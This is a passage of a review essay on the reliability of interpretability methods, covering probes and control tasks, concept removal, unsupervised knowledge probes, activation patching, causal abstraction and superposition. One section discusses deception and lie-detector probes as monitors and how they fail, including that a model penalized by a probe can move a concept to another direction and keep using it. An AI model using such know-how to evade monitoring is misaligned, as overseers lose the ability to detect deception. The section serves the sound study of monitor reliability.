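The 1,000-unit probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could learn almost any labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell words apart.

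Two later papers dispute the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels are absent from the network's activations. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity seems safest to use for comparing probes on the same task.

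Researchers still use control tasks, and can adapt them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is good evidence that the probes read more than position, but a selective probe can still read something the network does not use, like b in the example above.

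### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some networks, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Other networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Ravichander and colleagues then probed both groups for tense, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

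For a BiLSTM that averaged its hidden states, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on the past tense alone. Results were also similar for the other networks and for whether the subject or object was singular. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%, and it still depended little on whether the task could use tense.

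They also built an artificial task with strings of letters, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect "c" well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

The assumption that a network uses whatever a probe can read is therefore false in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that probes could read sentiment even from a BERT with random weights. Ravichander and colleagues consider a failed probe more informative than a successful one. They still see a use for probes when another system will take the activations as input, since it then matters what information the activations contain, regardless of how it got there.

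### Removing a property to test its use

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction. They repeated this with a new probe trained on what remained, until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

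Any large change to the activations may hurt the network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the property does, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | Property removed (%) | Random directions removed (%) |
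|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing each one hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

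The finding about phrases applies to BERT's last layer when the input includes the word to be predicted, which is why accuracy is so high. When that word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, a slightly larger drop than random removal caused. Removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. So the network may not use a property at the layer where a probe reads it, but may still have used it in an earlier layer.

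### Objections to removal

Removal assumes that the probe's direction contains the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even under favourable conditions. If a and b in the earlier example are correlated, a probe for b may put some weight on a, even if b alone predicts every label. This happens because training favours the widest gap between the two classes, and a correlated feature can widen it.

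Suppose the probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction changes the first number from a to 0.64a − 0.48b, which is now the network's output. For the state (1, 2), the output falls from 1 to −0.32. The network ignored b until the removal mixed b into the output, but a researcher who saw its performance drop would conclude that it had been using b all along. In experiments, when Kumar and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that did not use a property, the classifiers either began to use it or became less accurate.

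In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments. For two of the properties, grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech, removing random directions this time did more harm than removing the property. The original method needed over 760 projections for each, and a BERT activation has only 768 numbers, so the projections removed most of the activation.

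They then tried LEACE, a newer technique that needed only 41 projections for grammatical relations. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 86.82%, while random removal lowered it only to 93.71%. This supports the claim that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss is about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Their other replacement technique, which uses each class's average activation, also reduced accuracy more than random removal did for all three properties.

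Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) partly defend the approach in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They used BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". An ideal intervention would completely change the subject's grammatical number without affecting that of "keys". No method achieved both in every layer, but methods that turned singular into plural were far more reliable than methods that removed the information about number. They argue that critics had mostly tested removal and should not reject all such interventions on that evidence.

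Canby and colleagues measured success with further probes trained on separate data where the two numbers were uncorrelated. That avoids Kumar and colleagues' problem for this pair of properties, but not for properties that nobody thought to separate. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method changes the target property completely, again as judged by probes.

### A probe for what the model "knows"

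Labels are a further problem if the aim is to find out what a model knows, because people can only label what they themselves know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that needs no labels. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the activations for each and subtracted the average for all "Yes" texts or all "No" texts, to remove the trace of the answer word itself. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

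[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues explicitly assumed that truth satisfies consistency conditions like these and that few other features of a language model are likely to.

On ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore seemed to read information that the model had but did not output.

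Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency conditions without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let v be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = v and p⁻ = 1 − v makes the first term zero because the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second term zero because one of them is always 0, so no probe for truth can score better.

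The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favour probes that track truth. To check, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, the consistency-based probe instead identified the added word perfectly.

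In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

The premise that consistency identifies knowledge is false in general. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, points out that the method implicitly assumed knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. On the original datasets, that feature often did match the right answer, which explains the good accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

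### Truth and deception probes in 2026

Most recent truth and deception probes use labels, and their training data differ widely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took eight linear probes from earlier work and tested them on language models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the character's beliefs therefore fails, though it may still be detecting something real about the role.

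They first compared false answers given in character with true answers given as the assistant. Most probes did well, but the instruction to play a character was enough to identify the false answers, so they then placed both answers after the same instruction. They also built a test of obedience, in which the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. For example, the model's reply to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets was either "[11]" or "(13)". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

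| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
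| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The obedience scores suggest that these probes had largely learned to detect whether a reply complied with instructions. Honest replies usually comply, so honesty and compliance tend to occur together in ordinary training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case, where all of a probe's training examples come from situations in which the model complies. The truth and the prescribed answer then determine each other exactly, so accuracy on more examples of the same kind cannot show which of them the probe has learned. The evaluation has to include cases where they disagree.

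Von Klinski and colleagues included such cases in their own probe's training data. They instructed the model to answer questions wrongly, supplied both the right and the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The perfect obedience score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to produce it. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on these characters.

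Other confounding properties probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a mix of lies and tested them on four other kinds told by language models. A linear probe on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 scored an AUC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for instance about being human or an AI. It scored 0.56 when the model hid a user's gender, 0.31 when it gave wrong answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, and 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

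New probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93. They read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers. The difficulty is finding one direction that works for every kind of lie.

Truth probes handle some changes of data better than others. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), earlier studies found that they transfer well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to complex question sets, and that some probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites findings that probes trained on a single dataset lose about 25% in accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 transfer robustly. It proposes that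 networks contain both general and topic-specific truth directions, which would explain the mixed results. In November, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still described transfer between datasets as challenging and listed paraphrases and typing errors among the changes that disrupt probes.

A probe that appears to transfer also needs checking. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three shared a template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this template.

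The assumption that a deception probe will work on new kinds of deception was therefore false in the cases tested. Training probes on broad data that included examples separating truth from obedience made the assumption hold more often.

### When a probe only has to predict

A developer might reply that a probe whose score reliably rises when a model deceives is a useful monitor, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that explanations should be judged by whether they support prediction and control. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls linear probes "a workhorse" of the field, although they teach little about how a model works. It notes that Anthropic used one to estimate how often a model recognised that it was being tested.

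*AgentDecept* (2026) uses probes to look for deception in records of Gemini acting as an agent. The probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes those records, so they can't show what Gemini computed, let alone what it used. The probe for falsified information still had an AUC of 0.979.

The probe performed much worse as an alarm. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. In 100,000 harmless turns, those thresholds would produce about 2,000 and 1,000 false alarms. The paper recommends using probes alongside other evidence, which is consistent with these figures.

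Even a monitor used only for prediction needs its score to track deception wherever it runs. If its direction actually tracks obedience, it will work only until a model is instructed to lie. Training can also break the relationship between score and deception. Astral Codex Ten points out that if developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects a concept, the model can learn to store the concept in another direction and keep using it. The probe's score would then fall while the behaviour stayed the same, so the probe's earlier accuracy would no longer be evidence that it works.

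## Does changing an activation reveal the mechanism?

Intervening on an activation seems to show directly whether the network uses it, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. Elazar and colleagues intervened to test whether BERT used particular properties, but researchers more often intervene on part of a network to find out which behaviour that part carries out.

### How ablation and patching work

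A researcher ablates a component by running the network on a prompt, running it again with that component's activation replaced, and comparing the outputs. The component might be a whole layer or an attention head, which is one of several parallel units in an attention block. The simplest replacement is all zeros. Resample ablation instead uses the same component's activation on an unrelated prompt, which keeps the values in a realistic range.

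In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Save the activation of one component.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation.

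If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling the location. Researchers typically repeat this for every component and conclude that the mechanism lies where the effects are largest. They assume that a component with little effect is not involved, and that a component with a large effect does the same job when its activation is left unchanged.

### Backup components

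Suppose two components produce the numbers A and B, the output is max(A, B), and A = B = 1. Setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, although ablating both changes the output to 0.

Both components in this example are active all along, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found components that contribute more only after another is removed. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

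One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because damage to one layer ought to harm the layers that depend on it.

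The later layers were compensating for the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feedforward layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. These reactions were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

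Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found similar backup heads and suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it could teach a network to cope with missing parts. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

In the cases tested, it was therefore wrong to assume that a component is unimportant if removing it changes the output little. Later layers usually compensated only partly for the removal, so ablation still gives some information about importance. McGrath and colleagues recommend also checking how later layers respond, because comparing the output before and after ablation cannot show this.

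### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues reasoned that if researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should know where to change it. To find the location, they used a form of patching called causal tracing. For example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers that to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

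Restoring feedforward layers in the early and middle part of the network had the largest effect on average. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, therefore changes the weights of one such layer to make the model give a new answer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts outside layer 6, for instance in layers 16 to 20.

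If tracing identifies the best place to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change there. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Factors used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
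| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Almost every edit had succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

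The assumption that tracing shows where to edit was false in the cases tested, which covered two models and two sets of short factual statements. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, but that an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

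### A patch that creates its own effect

Replacing the activation of a whole layer changes many features at once. To isolate one feature, researchers can patch along a single direction v in the space of activations. If v has length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

where h_base is the activation in the run being altered and h_source the one from the other prompt. The formula replaces the base's position along v with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

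Makelov and colleagues showed how such a patch can mislead. In a small version of their example, the network's state is (c, d) and its output is d. The base state is (−1, 0), the source state is (1, 0), and the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v · h_source = 1/√2 and v · h_base = −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although the network never uses c, and d was 0 in both original states. The patch picks up the difference in c and writes it into d. Other patches between the same two states expose the problem:

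| What the researcher patches | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| c alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call c disconnected because no later part of the model uses it. They call d dormant because it stays constant on ordinary inputs, although changing it can change the output. They expected to find such pairs in the feedforward layers of real language models. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected.

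They tested this on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which name came first, and later heads use it to copy the right name. The feedforward block of layer 8 appeared to play no significant part.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in that feedforward block and in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every block adds its results. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, where 100% means no preference remains.

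| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feedforward results resemble the small example. Patching one direction has a substantial effect, but patching the whole activation does not, and most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the network ignores. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. But in the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect without the ignored part. Every signal at that position has to pass through the residual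 stream, which makes a misleading detour less likely.

The same problem may explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds no fact. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used changes along a single direction to closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, every edit score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a new route to the output, even if the fact was not stored in that layer.

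### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them developed, and object to calling these results illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later parts of the network, so even a good explanation can include a disconnected part.

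Their main example is a network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a good direction. But part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). For a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the remainder changes it only to 1.8, which is 20% as large a change, so the test would reject a good direction.

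This result depends on the length of the remainder, however. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, which here is (0, 2, 1)/√5. With that direction, the output is 1 + (4/√5) × √5 = 5, the full change. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection, which they expected it to strengthen. It doesn't validate the test, though, because the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same remainder after rescaling and would also pass. A network with a single output is too simple to settle whether the test works.

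Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments because the direction in the feedforward block switched only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. They regard that as a failure to find anything, and report that DAS reached about 85% in their study of another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so one can matter without switching the answer by itself. The model typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would still leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1 in favour of that name, so the model's confidence would fall substantially but its answer would stay the same.

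In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts. This is a good reason to test any trained direction on new examples.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feedforward block. The groups disagree about what a direction with a disconnected part means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the feedforward block might really contain two signals that normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because a misleading direction should exist in almost any feedforward layer between two communicating components. Under either interpretation, the patch in the (c, d) calculation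 produced an effect that the network does not produce by itself.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. In the max(A, B) example, A alone reproduces the output, and so does B alone. These two circuits are equally small and share no components, so the circuit is not identifiable, meaning that the available data do not determine a unique answer.

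In 2025, Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks and, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found multiple incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. They found these both when they identified a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they chose an algorithm and then looked for matching parts. A researcher who stops at the first circuit that works would not notice the others.

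*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and Nanda, who found that causal methods are sensitive to the design of the experiment. In the studies above, for example, the feedforward direction in GPT-2 seems important when measured by the change in preference (46.7%) but negligible when measured by the share of switched answers (4.2%). McGrath and colleagues used replacement activations from 15 other prompts because the result varied substantially with the replacement.

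The choice of inputs can also leave more than one interpretation possible. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose a masculine word. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might detect doctors or men. Only detecting doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Intervening on the neuron gives the same result in both cases, so the data must include people with only one of the two properties. Data for deception probes must likewise separate truth from obedience.

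### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For the task with two names, one candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose the answer. The order is the algorithm's intermediate variable. To look for it in the network, a researcher trains an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, with some places reserved for the variable. The test then has four steps:

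1. Run the network on a base and a source sentence, and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the base's numbers in the reserved places with the source's.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS is the version in which φ only rotates the space of activations.

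A high accuracy seems to show that the network implements the algorithm. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
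- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for most networks in use, with some exceptions. The result is possible because each input produces distinct activations. An unrestricted map can therefore handle every combination of base and source separately, sending each to an activation that yields the required answer. Because the map works much like a lookup table, its success provides little evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

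They then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on the name task for models with random weights. It also worked for the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the largest model's training, even though that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Since the random models cannot solve the task, these results go beyond the theorem.

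### The assumption of linearity

The theorem no longer applies if φ must be linear. A linear map multiplies every activation by the same weights, so it cannot handle each input separately. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

Restricting φ in this way assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so a linear map could miss it. A more flexible map might find that information, but might also succeed on a network that does not use it. They know of no principled way to choose between linear and more flexible maps. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes.

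Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to train it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that the relevant maps were hard to find in practice, and discusses whether to allow only a narrower class of maps.

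Work from 2026 suggests that even using linear maps does not ensure that an intervention reveals the mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under interventions, this does not establish where the network represents each variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe linear maps that find a variable the network does not use.

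One thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but its output connects to nothing, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Replacing the activation for "man" with the one for "woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to set the verb's number.

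The geometry is similar to the example with (c, d), but the direction that changes the output is one the model constantly uses for another purpose. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS also finds such false variables in language models without added neurons, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in these experiments were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

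An intervention on a variable can therefore have the predicted effect even when the network doesn't use that variable. *Parasite Features* still treats the predicted effect as necessary, so a failed intervention counts against a proposed mechanism, at least for the kind of map the researcher tried.

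## Are single neurons the right unit, and is superposition the reason they look mixed?

The thought experiment in *Parasite Features* used a neuron that stood for exactly one concept, the gender of the subject. Early interpretability research often assumed that neurons in real networks were like this, which would mean that every network came already divided into parts people could name. Researchers then found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that explanation argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

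### How researchers name a neuron

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at its top-activating examples. They run the network on a large collection of texts or images, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the few dozen with the highest values. If these all show dogs, the researchers call it a dog neuron. This assumes that the strongest examples are typical of the rest, and that the collection includes examples of everything the neuron responds to.

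Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for text about sport and 8 for dates of birth. Its top-activating examples would all be about sport in a collection of newspaper articles, but would all be dates of birth in a collection of scientists' biographies. A researcher who had only one of the collections would see what looked like clear evidence of a single concept and would have no reason to doubt it.

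Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the concept a neuron in BERT appeared to stand for changed with the dataset (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the findings that led researchers away from studying single neurons.

Feature visualization starts from random noise, rather than a collection of images, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting picture may be unlike anything the network normally processes. Suppose a unit computes A + B, where A rises to 10 for photographs of dogs, while B is zero for every photograph and reaches 50 for one artificial pattern. The visualization would show the pattern, although the unit detects dogs in practice. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks that behave much like this,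 with visualizations unrelated to what the units respond to in ordinary photographs.

The assumption that a neuron responds only to the concept found in the examples that activate it most strongly was therefore false in the cases tested. Those examples show that the neuron responds to the concept, but not that it responds to nothing else.

### Cats, cars and superposition

Some neurons look mixed even within a single list of top examples. The best-known case comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which describes a neuron in an image model "that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Neurons like this are called polysemantic.

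*Zoom In* also described a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and they called this superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) investigated when this can happen, using small networks trained on artificial data. The networks had to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. A calculation with three features and two numbers shows how that is possible. Give each feature a direction, with the three spaced evenly around a circle:

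A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing some features means adding up their directions. Checking whether a feature is present means multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
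| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, they interfere and each is recovered at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out. Neither stored number stands for one concept. The second, for example, is positive for B and negative for C.

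Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present independently with probability p, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing A and B exactly and always reporting C as absent gives an average squared error of p. When p is 0.01, the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller. When p is 0.5, the triangle is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.50). As features became rarer, the trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* switched abruptly between ways of storing them, and they arranged some in triangles and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about whether real networks do the same.

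A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, stored as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles and the network has room for both. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* observes that many researchers and grantmakers conflate the two, which has led to confused research proposals.

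Much of the field thus relied on the hidden assumption that neurons look mixed because the network is using superposition. It turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the overlapping features.

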